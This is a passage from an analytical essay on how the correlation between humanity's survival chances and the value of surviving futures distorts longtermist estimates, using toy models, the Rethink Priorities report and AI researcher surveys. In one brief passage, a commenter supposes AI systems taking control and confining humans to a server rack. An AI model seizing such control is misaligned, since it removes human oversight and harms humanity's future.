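How far risk persists depends on its source, and Sittler describes two possibilities. In one, a few causes such as great-power war and pandemics account for most of the risk, and a civilisation that survived a thousand centuries would almost certainly have dealt with them. In the other, which he takes from Bostrom, inventing technologies is like drawing balls from an urn, and a black ball destroys civilisation. If the urn is bottomless, every century brings new draws, and if nobody also knows what share of the balls are black, risk is both uncertain and persistent, as in the two-state example.

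*Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes risks that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from transition risks, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. A civilisation that survives a transition may not have to face it again, so a dangerous transition is weaker evidence of a short future than a continuing risk is, although it may still be evidence of bad government.

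A reader of Thorstad's forum post objected that constant risk is implausible because dangerous worlds are less likely to survive. In the reader's sporting analogy, a team that was expected to win 30% of its games but wins more than half was probably better than expected, rather than lucky game after game. Similarly, a civilisation that has lasted 79 centuries probably faced less risk than people had feared, and will probably face less than they feared in the 80th.

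The two-state example behaves this way even though the risk in each state never changes. The average risk is 10.5% in the first century and 3.0% in the eleventh for civilisations that survive the first ten. The world therefore seems to be getting safer to someone who looks only at the average chance of surviving to each date.

The chance of reaching each century is not enough to calculate the value of prevention. Suppose everyone knew that risk would start at 10.5% and fall along the same path as in the two-state example, but because people were learning to manage it. The chance of reaching each century would be the same, and the total value would still be 51.5 centuries. But removing this century's risk would be worth 6.0 centuries, six times as much as in the two-state example, because the world it saved would become safer. In the two-state example, no world becomes safer, and average risk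 falls only because dangerous worlds are less likely to survive. A sum like Sittler's, with a single P(t) for each period, cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Twenty fixed scenarios

Thorstad's model covers only a few combinations of risk and growth. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers many more. The model works in years instead of centuries and lets both risk and value follow any path:

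E(w) = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

The report combines four paths for risk with five for value, giving 20 scenarios. Risk can stay constant, decay exponentially, be high for one period and then low, or be high for two periods separated by a safer one. Value can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or grow quickly and then level off. Muñoz Morán also varies how long an intervention keeps risk down, from one year to 2,000. The report calls this duration "persistence", but in the two-state example persistence is a property of the risk itself, not of the intervention.

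Each scenario in the model pairs one fixed risk path with one fixed value path, so risk and value cannot covary within a scenario. Covariance would appear when averaging over scenarios, but the report does not take this average or assign probabilities to the pairs. It lists a Monte Carlo analysis, which would draw many sets of inputs at random, as possible future work.

The probabilities chosen at that step can greatly change the result. The next table gives four of the report's results, in years of value at the 2023 level, for an intervention that removes 0.01% of the risk for five years. "Time of perils" is the path on which risk is high now and falls if humanity survives.

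| Risk path | Constant value | Cubic growth in value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 |

Suppose, for illustration, that the two risk paths are equally likely, as are the two value paths. If risk and value are independent, each combination has a probability of 25% and the intervention is worth about 13,650 years. If the time of perils always goes with cubic growth, and constant risk with constant value, it is worth 27,300 years. If the pairings are reversed, it is worth 0.17 years. The separate probabilities for risk and value are the same in all three cases, so they don't determine the intervention's value even roughly.

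The first pairing seems more plausible than the last. Researchers use cubic growth to model expansion through space, which Sittler says may also reduce risk, as an exception to his first assumption. But nobody has estimated how strong the connection is.

A one-in-a-million probability of the time of perils with cubic growth contributes 0.055 years to the intervention's expected value, about a hundred times its whole value under constant risk and constant value. The version of the report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum is therefore too reassuring when it says that, because every scenario has a finite value, a minuscule credence in one of them won't overshadow the collective view.

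The report also leaves out futures with negative value and interventions that improve the value path, though it lists both as possible extensions. Without them, the model can't represent a world that is both dangerous and bad to live in, or compare saving such a world with improving it.

### If risk falls to near zero

The strongest challenge to the assumption of constant risk is that a surviving civilisation may become almost perfectly safe. Shulman (2022) makes this case in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, a reply to a post that estimated that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. He thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Pablo's *Duration of the time of perils* reproduces his reasons. Wealth and technology could protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and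 sterilisation could stop biological attacks, and space settlements could survive local disruption. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI and enforce treaties against war for billions of years.

In a passage that also appears in the comments on Thorstad's post, Shulman argues that if such a state is more than 50% likely, civilisation's life expectancy is very long. He cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that over long periods the lowest plausible discount rate dominates, because the possibilities with higher rates soon contribute little.

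Weitzman's point alone adds little to the value of prevention. It applies in the two-state example, where the safe world accounts for 96% of the total value, yet removing this century's risk is still worth only one century. The gain is large only if later risk is far lower than this century's in at least one of the worlds, as Shulman's reasons would imply.

In the next table, the example is changed so that risk stays at 1% or 20% per century, depending on the state, for a given number of centuries and then falls to one in a million per century in both states. The gains are from removing all of this century's risk.

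| Length of the dangerous period, including this century | Gain by the product of averages (centuries) | True gain (centuries) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 105,000 | 105,000 | None |
| 3 centuries | 85,100 | 68,900 | 1.2 times |
| 10 centuries | 55,000 | 18,000 | 3.1 times |
| 50 centuries | 32,100 | 3,060 | 10.5 times |
| Never ends | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 times |

If the danger ends with this century, both worlds have equally long futures once they survive it, so the covariance is zero. If it lasts three centuries, the product of averages is only slightly too high. On Shulman's view, therefore, prevention is tens of thousands of times more valuable than in the original example, and the product of averages is nearly accurate. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the dangerous world almost never reaches safety, and nearly all the gain comes from reducing the small risk in the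 safe world.

Thorstad agrees that a short time of perils followed by very low risk could make prevention astronomically valuable, but doubts that this will happen. He argues, for example, that settling space soon would protect mainly against natural disasters. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6 this century. Thorstad also doubts that humanity will become wise enough quickly enough, or that richer societies will buy enough safety. However, he sets aside an important part of Shulman's case, the argument that AI could end the dangerous period.

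Shulman's view can matter even to someone who thinks it is very unlikely. Suppose someone is sure that this century's risk is 20%, and thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century straight afterwards. Otherwise, it stays at 20%. Removing this century's risk is then worth three centuries in expectation, compared with one if risk were certain to stay at 20%. Thorstad replied to arguments of this kind that uncertainty about the time of perils might still reduce the value longtermists can claim for lowering risk by three to ten orders of magnitude, leaving them less room to absorb other objections. In this example, the value would be 200,000 centuries if the fall in risk were certain, so uncertainty reduces it by nearly five orders of magnitude.

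The covariance can also reappear if only some worlds become safe. A reader of Thorstad's post passed on a friend's warning that analysts may "borrow" the risk reduction from permanently vulnerable worlds and the value of the future from permanently invulnerable ones. The large gains come from worlds that are only temporarily vulnerable.

Suppose that 45% of worlds face a 20% risk every century, 45% face a one-in-a-million risk every century, and 10% face a 20% risk this century and a one-in-a-million risk in each century after that. Averaged across these worlds, the risk this century is 11% and the expected future after surviving it is about 550,000 centuries. Multiplying the two averages gives a gain of 60,500 centuries from removing this century's risk. The true gain is about 20,000 centuries, and less than one of those centuries comes from the 90% of worlds that are permanently vulnerable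 or permanently safe.

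## When survival is unlikely: what the surviving worlds look like

MacAskill and Trammell's main comparison assumes that civilisation will probably survive this century. Some readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* thought this was far too optimistic. If civilisation has only a 1% chance of surviving, the worlds where it survives may look very different from the one people expect.

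A 2026 LessWrong post discusses whether people this pessimistic should still work on flourishing. Eliminating a 20% risk makes the future at most 1.25 times as valuable in expectation, while eliminating a 99% risk could make it 100 times as valuable. In the 99% case, work on flourishing could do more only by making surviving futures over 100 times better, which is possible only if they are now worth less than 1% of the best feasible future.

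The post accepts this arithmetic but argues that pessimists should not focus on flourishing, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones. When survival is rare, work on flourishing helps only in strange worlds. The post argues that these worlds are hard to reason about, differ greatly from one another, and have often been through an upheaval that erased earlier work. It says a sequel will discuss strategies for coping with these problems, but it already calls none of them attractive.

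### Selection by a rare event

In the next table, which is illustrative, an unusually careful world is improbable but much more likely to survive than an ordinary one.

| World | Probability | Chance of survival, s | Value if civilisation survives, f | Share of surviving worlds | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually careful | 2% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 80% | 1% |
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.002 | 0.09 | 20% | 99% |

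The overall chance of survival is about 1%, and the unweighted mean value is 9.8%. But four in five surviving worlds are careful, so the survival-weighted mean is 42%. The expected value of the future is 0.0042, over four times the 0.0010 obtained by multiplying the overall chance of survival by the unweighted mean.

A world rescued by a proportional cut in risk is worth about 9.5%, almost the same as an average world. In MacAskill and Trammell's example, rescued worlds were far below average and surviving worlds only slightly above it. The pattern reverses here because nearly every world ends in catastrophe, which makes needing a rescue very weak evidence about a world's value and survival much stronger evidence.

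The errors in the gains reverse too.

| | Plain averages (f = 9.8%) | Value given survival (F = 42%) | State by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from removing all risk | 0.097 | 0.415 | 0.094 |
| Gain from closing the whole shortfall | 0.0090 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| First gain divided by the second | 11 | 72 | 16 |

Multiplying the plain averages overstates the gain from removing risk by only 3%, but the gain from closing the shortfall by 55%, because most of the shortfall is in ordinary worlds, which almost never last long enough to benefit from an improvement. For removing risk, using the average value given survival is a worse mistake than multiplying the plain averages, because it values rescued ordinary worlds as if they were careful ones.

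The value of a small increase in the chance of survival again depends on which world it occurs in. Removing 1% of the risk in each world adds about one percentage point to the chance of survival, nearly all of it in the ordinary world, so each unit of extra survival is worth 9.5% of a best feasible future. Doubling the chance of survival in each world also adds about one percentage point, but most of it is in the careful world, so each unit is worth 42% of a best feasible future.

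When survival is unlikely, doubling its chance may be a better model of a safety programme's effect than removing 1% of the risk, which would raise the ordinary world's chance of survival sixfold, from 0.2% to 1.2%. If survival requires several independent things to go right, making one of them more likely multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor in every world where that thing was equally likely to begin with. The programme therefore adds most to the chance of survival in worlds where the other things were already likely to go right.

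### Does flourishing have to improve a hundredfold?

The hundredfold threshold is based on the assumption that the worlds added by removing risk would be as good as the worlds that survive already. In the example they are much worse, so removing all risk multiplies the value of the future by 23.5, not 100. Perfecting every surviving future would multiply it by only 2.4, so reducing risk could still add far more value.

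Flourishing can be the larger problem without a hundredfold improvement if ordinary worlds are nearly worthless. Suppose the careful world is worth 40% and the ordinary one 0.1%, with the same chances of survival as before. Removing all risk would then make the future 2.8 times as valuable, and perfecting surviving futures would make it 3.1 times as valuable. Flourishing is the larger problem only when E[s] exceeds E[f], so at 99% risk the average world must be worth less than 1%, though surviving worlds can be worth much more. This is still a bleak assumption, because it implies that rescuing almost any world would achieve almost nothing.

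MacAskill gives a more general reason not to look only at survival. When two factors are imperfectly correlated across many possible actions, the action with the highest product of the two is unlikely to be the one that does best on either factor alone. This is true at any level of risk. But the best action might lower the chance of survival only slightly in exchange for some flourishing, so the argument doesn't show that a pessimist should make flourishing the main goal.

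### Surviving for bad reasons

Carefulness is only one reason a world might survive. The LessWrong post also lists an AI-enabled coup, terrorist attacks that halt AI development by destroying data centres, and a collapse in which people lose most of their knowledge. These could leave surviving worlds worse than average. If the 2% world in the example is a dictatorship worth 1% instead of a careful world worth 50%, the survival-weighted mean falls to 2.6%, and the product of the averages is 3.4 times too high. When survival is rare, surviving worlds can therefore differ greatly from average ones, but whether they are better or worse depends on why they survive.

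What the surviving worlds look like also depends on what counts as survival. A commenter on the post pointed out that AI systems might take control and leave humans permanently confined, as uploaded minds, to the equivalent of one rack of servers. Such a future might hold far more value than all of human history but still very little on a cosmic scale.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that humans keep control and have a future worth 40%, and a 9% chance that they live on in a server rack, in a future worth 0.01%. If both outcomes count as survival, the chance of survival is 10% and the value given survival is about 4%. If only the first counts, the figures are 1% and 40%. The expected value is almost identical, but a pessimist who counts both will see much more room to improve surviving futures. Under the SF model's near-zero band, the server rack counts as a failure to survive, so giving those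 humans a larger share of the future would count as improving the chance of survival.

### Luck

Conditioning on survival need not change much, even when survival is very unlikely. In the post's example, someone is certain that survival depends entirely on one AI system's random initial parameters, which have a 1% chance of being good. If humanity survives, this person learns only that the parameters were good. Governments, companies and public opinion are just as they would have been otherwise, so survival is worth the same in the surviving worlds as it is on average, and the covariance is zero.

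The post's author expects that, on most views, surviving worlds that are strange throughout will outnumber those that were merely lucky, but this depends on very small probabilities. In the careful-world example, 0.8% of all worlds are careful and survive, while 0.2% are ordinary and lucky. If an ordinary world's chance of a lucky escape were 2% instead of 0.2%, the survival-weighted mean would fall from 42% to 21%. If it were 0.02%, the mean would be 49%. A forecaster who is confident that ordinary worlds almost always perish may have no good way to choose between these probabilities. The choice hardly affects the unweighted mean or the value of a rescued world.

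### Harder to reason about

The first of the three problems the post raises is that trends and models drawn from today's world may not apply in the worlds that survive. For instance, if researchers learn to upload human brains by 2030, earlier economic trends become a poor guide. This problem could make estimates of f less reliable without moving them up or down, in which case it would not affect the covariance.

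But survival can also change what a person should believe, including about ethics. The post supposes that someone is unsure whether animals have as much moral weight as humans and whether anyone can build machines as smart as humans. Both questions depend partly on whether humans are special in some deep way. Survival is much more likely if nobody can build such machines, so it is evidence that humans are special and therefore against animals having equal weight. With the post's numbers, the person's credence in equal weight falls from 59% to 34%.

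The following illustrative figures produce the same fall:

1. The person gives a 35% chance to humans being special. If they are, there is a 20% chance that animals have equal weight and, independently, a 20% chance that nobody can build machines as smart as humans.
2. If humans are not special, these chances are 80% and 2%. The overall credence in equal weight is therefore 0.35 × 20% + 0.65 × 80%, or 59%.
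3. Civilisation is certain to survive if nobody can build the machines, and has a 1.5% chance if somebody can. Survival then has a chance of 21.2% if humans are special and about 3.5% if they are not.
4. Given survival, the probability that humans are special rises to 77%, and the credence in equal weight falls to 34%.

This does produce a covariance. Suppose that a surviving civilisation would farm animals on a vast scale, and that its future is worth 10% if animals matter less than humans and −10% if they matter equally. The unweighted mean value is −1.8%, but the survival-weighted mean is 3.2%. Among worlds that would end in catastrophe, the credence that animals matter equally is 62%, so a rescued world is worth −2.3% on average. A person with these beliefs should expect a surviving future to be good on average, but should oppose a cut that lowers risk by the same proportion in every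 world.

The calculation puts the two moral views on a single scale of value, which many philosophers would dispute. It also requires real doubt about whether anyone can build the machines. If someone were certain that they can be built, survival in this example would give them no evidence about human specialness, and their credence would stay at 59%.

### More varied

Worlds can survive for very different reasons, so an intervention that helps in one may do harm in another. Suppose that superintelligent AI causes extinction if governments are about as sane as people expect. Humanity might survive because governments are much saner than that and act on early warnings, or because they are much less sane and start a nuclear war over something trivial before anyone builds the AI. Shifting power from AI companies to governments would probably improve the future in the first case and make it worse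 in the second.

The author uses a toy model to support the claim that surviving worlds vary more when survival is unlikely. Each possible world is a point on a plane, and probability follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin. Points called attractors are scattered across the plane, some marked for extinction and others for survival, and each world shares the fate of its nearest attractor. If most of the region near the origin is closest to extinction attractors, the surviving worlds lie in separate regions, often far apart.

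The result depends on there being several islands. In a simpler version, worlds differ only in how sane their governments are, with a standard deviation of 1. If the sanest 0.5% and the least sane 0.5% survive, the standard deviation among survivors is 2.9, so they vary much more than worlds in general. If only the sanest 1% survive, the standard deviation is 0.3. These survivors are just as rare but closely resemble one another, so planning for them would be easier than planning for all worlds.

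Survivors can vary in this way even when the covariance between survival and value is zero. If value rises steadily with sanity, the very sane and very foolish survivors have the same average value as all worlds together. But an intervention that improves f by an amount g gains E[sg], so whether to choose it depends on how g varies with survival. Suppose shifting power to governments adds three percentage points of value in sane worlds and subtracts three in foolish ones. Averaged over survivors, it gains 0.6 points if 60% of them are sane and loses 0.6 if 40% are. People could easily disagree about that proportion, and so about whether the intervention is good.

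One response is to wait until it is possible to tell which kind of world this is, and shift power only if it is a sane one. If 60% of surviving worlds are sane, this would gain 1.8 points on average, three times as much as acting now. But money and institutions set aside for this would have to last until then, and whatever saved the world might destroy them.

### Upheaval

The third problem is that the event that saves a world may also undo earlier work to improve its future. If current policies lead to extinction, a world that survives has probably changed its policies drastically, and a law passed before the change may no longer matter.

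This is a matter of tractability, but it involves a covariance between survival and the effect of the intervention. Suppose a policy would improve the future by 5 percentage points in the ordinary world but by only 0.5 points in the careful world, because the reforms that made that world careful already achieve most of what the policy would. The average improvement is 4.9 points across all worlds but 1.4 points among surviving worlds, so an analyst who multiplied the overall average by the chance of survival would overstate the benefit about 3.5 times. This holds even if the two worlds' futures would be equally good without the policy.

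MacAskill already considers tractability the strongest argument against his view, and the reason he isn't confident that flourishing deserves higher priority than survival. Upheaval would affect his suggested projects unequally. Giving advanced AI good values would do little if humanity survived because terrorists destroyed the data centres, at least until someone rebuilt them. Work to prevent a few people from seizing power would already have failed in a world that survived because of a coup. By contrast, Denkenberger's preparations for feeding people after a global catastrophe would be most useful in a world that survived because of a collapse.

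Selection can also favour work on flourishing. If a project improves the future by two percentage points in the careful world and has no effect in the ordinary one, its average effect is 0.04 points across all worlds but 1.6 points among survivors, 40 times as much. An example might be advice on space governance that only a careful government would follow. The third problem is therefore a strong objection to work that depends on today's institutions continuing, but a weak one to work designed for the worlds most likely to survive.

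Even in those worlds, there may be little that anyone can change. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) points out that a 10% chance of flourishing could mean two things. The outcome might depend on what people do, or there might be a 90% chance that flourishing is almost impossible and a 10% chance that it is almost guaranteed. Forethought models this uncertainty and finds that it makes work on flourishing look about half as promising. The reduction doesn't require any covariance, since it would apply even if worlds where flourishing is almost impossible were as likely to survive as worlds where it is almost guaranteed. But if careful worlds are the most likely to survive and almost certain to flourish without help, rare survival makes the problem worse, because most of the worlds that survive would not need the work.

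## Averaging the views of people who disagree about AI risk

In the examples so far, one person is unsure what the world is like. But many estimates of AI risk are averages of different people's answers, and an analyst could estimate the value of surviving futures in the same way. If the people who think survival unlikely also expect unusually good or bad futures for survivors, the two estimates covary across people. Multiplying the averages then gives the wrong expected value, even if each person's own estimates are consistent.

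### Two camps

In an illustrative example, the worried camp thinks AI will be very hard to control but would bring enormous benefits if people controlled it. The unworried camp thinks control will be easy but expects people to waste most of what AI makes possible.

| Camp | Weight | Chance of survival, s | Value if civilisation survives, f | s × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
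| Unworried | 50% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Average | | 0.575 | 0.35 | 0.1075 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.201, which is 87% more than the correct 0.1075. It is also more than either camp's own estimate, neither of which is above 0.12. The product is too high because it combines the unworried camp's high probability of survival with the high value the worried camp assigns to the future if we survive. The covariance is −0.375 × 0.25, or about −0.094.

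Averaging everyone's answers to "how good will the future be if we survive?" gives 35%. But someone who gives each camp a 50% chance of being right should expect a surviving future to be worth 0.1075/0.575, or 18.7%, because survival would raise the unworried camp's probability of being right from 50% to 83%. To get the correct F for the group, an analyst has to weight each person's answer by their estimate of the probability of survival.

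The product of averages errs in the opposite direction for the value of prevention. The worried camp values removing all risk at 0.48 and the unworried camp values it at 0.005, for an average of 0.2425. Multiplying average risk by average value gives only 0.149.

People might instead differ mainly in general optimism, so that those who expect survival also expect it to go well. If the two values of f in the table were swapped to reflect this, the future would be worth 0.295. An analyst who took s from one survey and f from another could not tell whether 0.1075 or 0.295 was right, because both are consistent with the same averages.

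### Why averaging creates the correlation

The covariance can arise even if every camp thinks survival and success are independent. Since a future worth 60% is as good as a 60% chance of a best feasible one, f can stand for the chance of success. Each camp could then multiply s by f to get its probability of both surviving and succeeding. These probabilities average 0.1075, but the average s times the average f is 0.201.

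Laddaga objected to averaging opinions because it fails to preserve independence in this way. Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied that the alternatives are limited. If the group's probability for any claim depends only on the members' probabilities for that claim, a method that always preserves independence must either adopt one member's opinions or break another condition that they impose.

*Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine opinions, also covers geometric pooling, which multiplies people's probabilities instead of adding them. The example has four possibilities, because survival or catastrophe can each occur in a world whose future would be a success or a failure. Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the camps' probabilities for each possibility, then rescales the results to sum to one. This preserves independence and gives the future a value of 0.199, which is also well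 above either camp's estimate.

### The survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, reports the largest survey that bears on both risk and value. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offering most of them $50. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses, and found no evidence that response bias had much effect on the results.

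AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The survey's web page gives the results for the 2,704 people who answered.

| Long-run impact on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for example if people flourish much more than now | 23% | 10% |
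| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, for example if humanity dies out | 9% | 5% |

This kind of question avoids the error in the total value of the future because each respondent gives the overall probability of each outcome, rather than its probability given survival. Suppose an extremely good outcome is worth 40% of a best feasible future, an on-balance good one 10%, and the others nothing. The average expected value is then 0.23 × 40% + 0.29 × 10%, or 12.1%, whatever the correlation across respondents. The median probabilities would not work, since they add up to only 75%.

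The mean answers alone don't determine the value of preventing extremely bad outcomes. Suppose that only extremely good outcomes have value, and that half the respondents give extremely bad outcomes an 18% chance while the other half give them no chance. If the worried half give extremely good outcomes no chance and the other half give them 46%, removing the risk is worth nothing. If the two halves swap their answers about extremely good outcomes, removing the risk is worth 5% of an extremely good future. In both cases, the mean answers are 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 23% for extremely good ones.

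The published results contain only hints about which case is closer to the truth. Grace and colleagues write that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones, as the worried camp in the example does. They found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents, 58% did so, which implies about 79% of the non-optimists. But this difference is partly automatic, because respondents who give more probability to bad outcomes are less likely to count as optimists.

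A simple correlation between the answers for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes would have a similar problem. Suppose one respondent puts extremely bad outcomes at 5% and another at 50%, and both think there is a 25% chance of an extremely good outcome if an extremely bad one is avoided. They would then put extremely good outcomes at 23.75% and 12.5%, respectively. The second respondent looks more pessimistic about both outcomes, but the two agree about the value of survival. A better test would first divide each person's probability of an extremely good outcome by their probability of avoiding an extremely bad one.

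No published study appears to have done this or measured the correlation in any other way. The anonymised answers are public, and AI Impacts announced open-source code for analysing them in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The reanalysis itself, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), focuses mainly on when AI will reach various milestones.

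The survey would still be an imperfect source for f. The question was about effects on humanity, so a respondent might call a future extremely good even if it achieved only a tenth of what is possible. The risk estimates also depend on the question's wording. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three more direct questions about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The mean answers ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%, compared with 9% for extremely bad outcomes.

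The 2023 results also predate much of the recent progress in AI. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 wave "should be out soon". No results from a 2024, 2025 or 2026 wave appear to have come out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as its comparison for an audience at Harvard, whose mean estimate before the event was 50.5%.

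### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 forecasters in 2022, including subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-run forecasts. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports that participants disagreed widely about threats from AI, nuclear war and pathogens, and that their disagreements hardly narrowed during the tournament. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The tournament's questions appear not to have covered how good the future would be if humanity survived, so its results cannot be used to estimate the correlation between survival and the value of survival.

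The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, has come closer. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In the next wave, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid.

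These forecasts concern a covariance across states of the world, not across people. The covariance is negative if value is measured by health, because the more dangerous state is then the better one. It is close to zero for life satisfaction, because most groups' median forecasts for the world average in 2040 stayed around 5.5 out of 10 at any speed of progress. Political freedom suggests a positive covariance, since the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress would leave two of today's eight largest democracies authoritarian by 2040. None of these measures covers the value of the very long-term future, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity need not be existential.

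Comparing groups gives conflicting evidence about the covariance across people. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Superforecasters also gave a 70% chance of AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while the public gave 35%. This suggests that people who expect more harm also expect more benefit. But comparing experts with superforecasters suggests the opposite. Fewer experts (57.5%) expected a positive impact, and experts were more worried about extinction in the earlier tournament.

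Group averages don't show how individuals' forecasts of risk and benefit are related. The institute has already matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters between two waves, so it could probably compare these forecasts for each person too. To estimate the covariance between survival and its value, it would also have to ask how good the long-term future would be given survival.

### When disagreement should count as uncertainty

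Averaging each person's product is right if one camp has the correct picture of the world and nobody knows which, but not if people's answers are only noisy measurements of the same quantities. Suppose two people measure a table that is 2 metres long and 1 metre wide. One gets 2.1 by 0.9, and the other gets 1.9 by 1.1. The average of their areas is 1.99 square metres, but multiplying the average length by the average width gives the correct area of 2 square metres.

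If the camps' answers differed from a true s of 0.575 and a true f of 0.35 only because of errors of this kind, the covariance across people would reflect correlated mistakes, and the future would be worth 0.201. If half of each camp's distance from the average were error, the covariance would be a quarter as large, and the future would be worth 0.178.

Disagreement about AI risk seems to reflect both rival pictures of the world and noise. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out what drives their disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the result as two polarised camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. This looks like a dispute between rival pictures of the world, and the tournament's lack of convergence fits that reading. But there is also plenty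 of noise. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which the public's estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question.

Even when the camps hold rival pictures, a person need not give them equal weight. The number of people in a camp matters only as evidence that the camp is right. If a person gives the worried camp a 10% chance of being right, the product of averages overstates the value of the future by 35%, compared with 87% under equal weights. The true value falls only slightly, from 0.1075 to 0.0975, because the two camps nearly agree about the total. But the value of removing all risk falls from 0.2425 to 0.0525, so the choice of weights can matter more than the covariance when valuing prevention.

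There is no obvious way to weight people's views by expertise. Field found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, and Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This could be because the arguments for worry are strong, or because people who already find AI alarming are more likely to study its risks.

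### Different scales of value

Some people seem to hold the worried camp's combination of views. One LessWrong commenter, replying to MacAskill's announcement of the *Better Futures* series, rejected estimates that put the chance of disaster below 10%, but thought solving alignment would probably bring near-optimal flourishing. The commenter expected one or more humans to end up in charge, and thought very few people would want to prevent flourishing in the very long term. MacAskill puts the risk at a little below 20% and thinks surviving futures are worth 10% or less.

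The heads of some leading AI companies may hold views closer to the commenter's. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of doom at about 10–25% while continuing to develop AI. They may expect a very good future if things go well, or they may simply believe that their rivals would build the technology anyway.

These examples show that the combination exists, but they don't show how common it is. They also may not show that people disagree about what a surviving future would be like. Another reader told the commenter that people's ideas of near-optimal flourishing probably differ a lot. The commenter and MacAskill could both expect a pleasant civilisation that never spreads far into space, but one could score it close to 100% and the other could score it at 10%.

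The benchmark makes this problem worse, because it depends on each person's own beliefs. Suppose the worried camp thinks civilisation could fill at most a few star systems, and the best future it considers feasible is a tenth as good as the unworried camp's. On the unworried camp's scale, the worried camp's f is then 0.06 instead of 0.60. The average of the products is 0.0535 and the product of the averages is 0.046, so the covariance rises from −0.094 to +0.0075. The covariance is positive whenever the worried camp's best feasible future is worth less than a sixth of the other camp's.

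If people disagree only about what is physically possible, a survey could avoid this by asking everyone to value the same described futures. Moral disagreement is harder to deal with. If one person thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good and another thinks the extra lives add little, they will value a galaxy-wide civilisation very differently, and no fact about the galaxy determines how to convert one person's values into the other's. One convention is to score extinction as 0 and each person's own best future as 1, which gives every moral view the same range. But a different convention could change the size or sign of the covariance, even if everyone's views stayed the same.

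## How large the term can be and when it changes a ranking

If every future is worth between 0 and 1, the average probability of survival and the average value of survival limit how large the covariance can be, even if it hasn't been measured.

### The limits

The derivation takes two steps:

1. Because s is at most 1, s × f is never more than f. Because f is at most 1, s × f is never more than s. The average of s × f therefore can't exceed the smaller of the two averages.
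2. Neither 1 − s nor 1 − f is ever negative, so their product isn't either. Multiplying it out shows that s × f is at least s + f − 1. It is also at least zero.

Averaging over the states gives

max(0, E[s] + E[f] − 1) ≤ E[sf] ≤ min(E[s], E[f])

Subtracting E[s]E[f] throughout gives limits on the covariance. In *Sharp Lower and Upper Bounds for the Covariance of Bounded Random Variables*, Hössjer and Sjölander (2021) prove the same limits for any two quantities with known averages and finite ranges. They also show that the limits are sharp, meaning that some distribution reaches each one.

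If average survival is 80% and average value is 10%, E[sf] lies between 0 and 0.10, so the covariance lies between −0.08 and +0.02. Multiplying the averages gives an expected value of 0.08, and the true figure is at most 25% higher. The gain from removing all risk is E[f] − E[sf], which lies between 0 and 0.10. The averages alone give a gain of 0.02, so the true gain can be up to five times as large. The following illustrative cases reach the two extremes.

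| Covariance | 80% of worlds | 20% of worlds | Value of the future | Gain from removing all risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest, +0.02 | s = 1, f = 0.125 | s = 0, f = 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lowest, −0.08 | s = 1, f = 0 | s = 0, f = 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |

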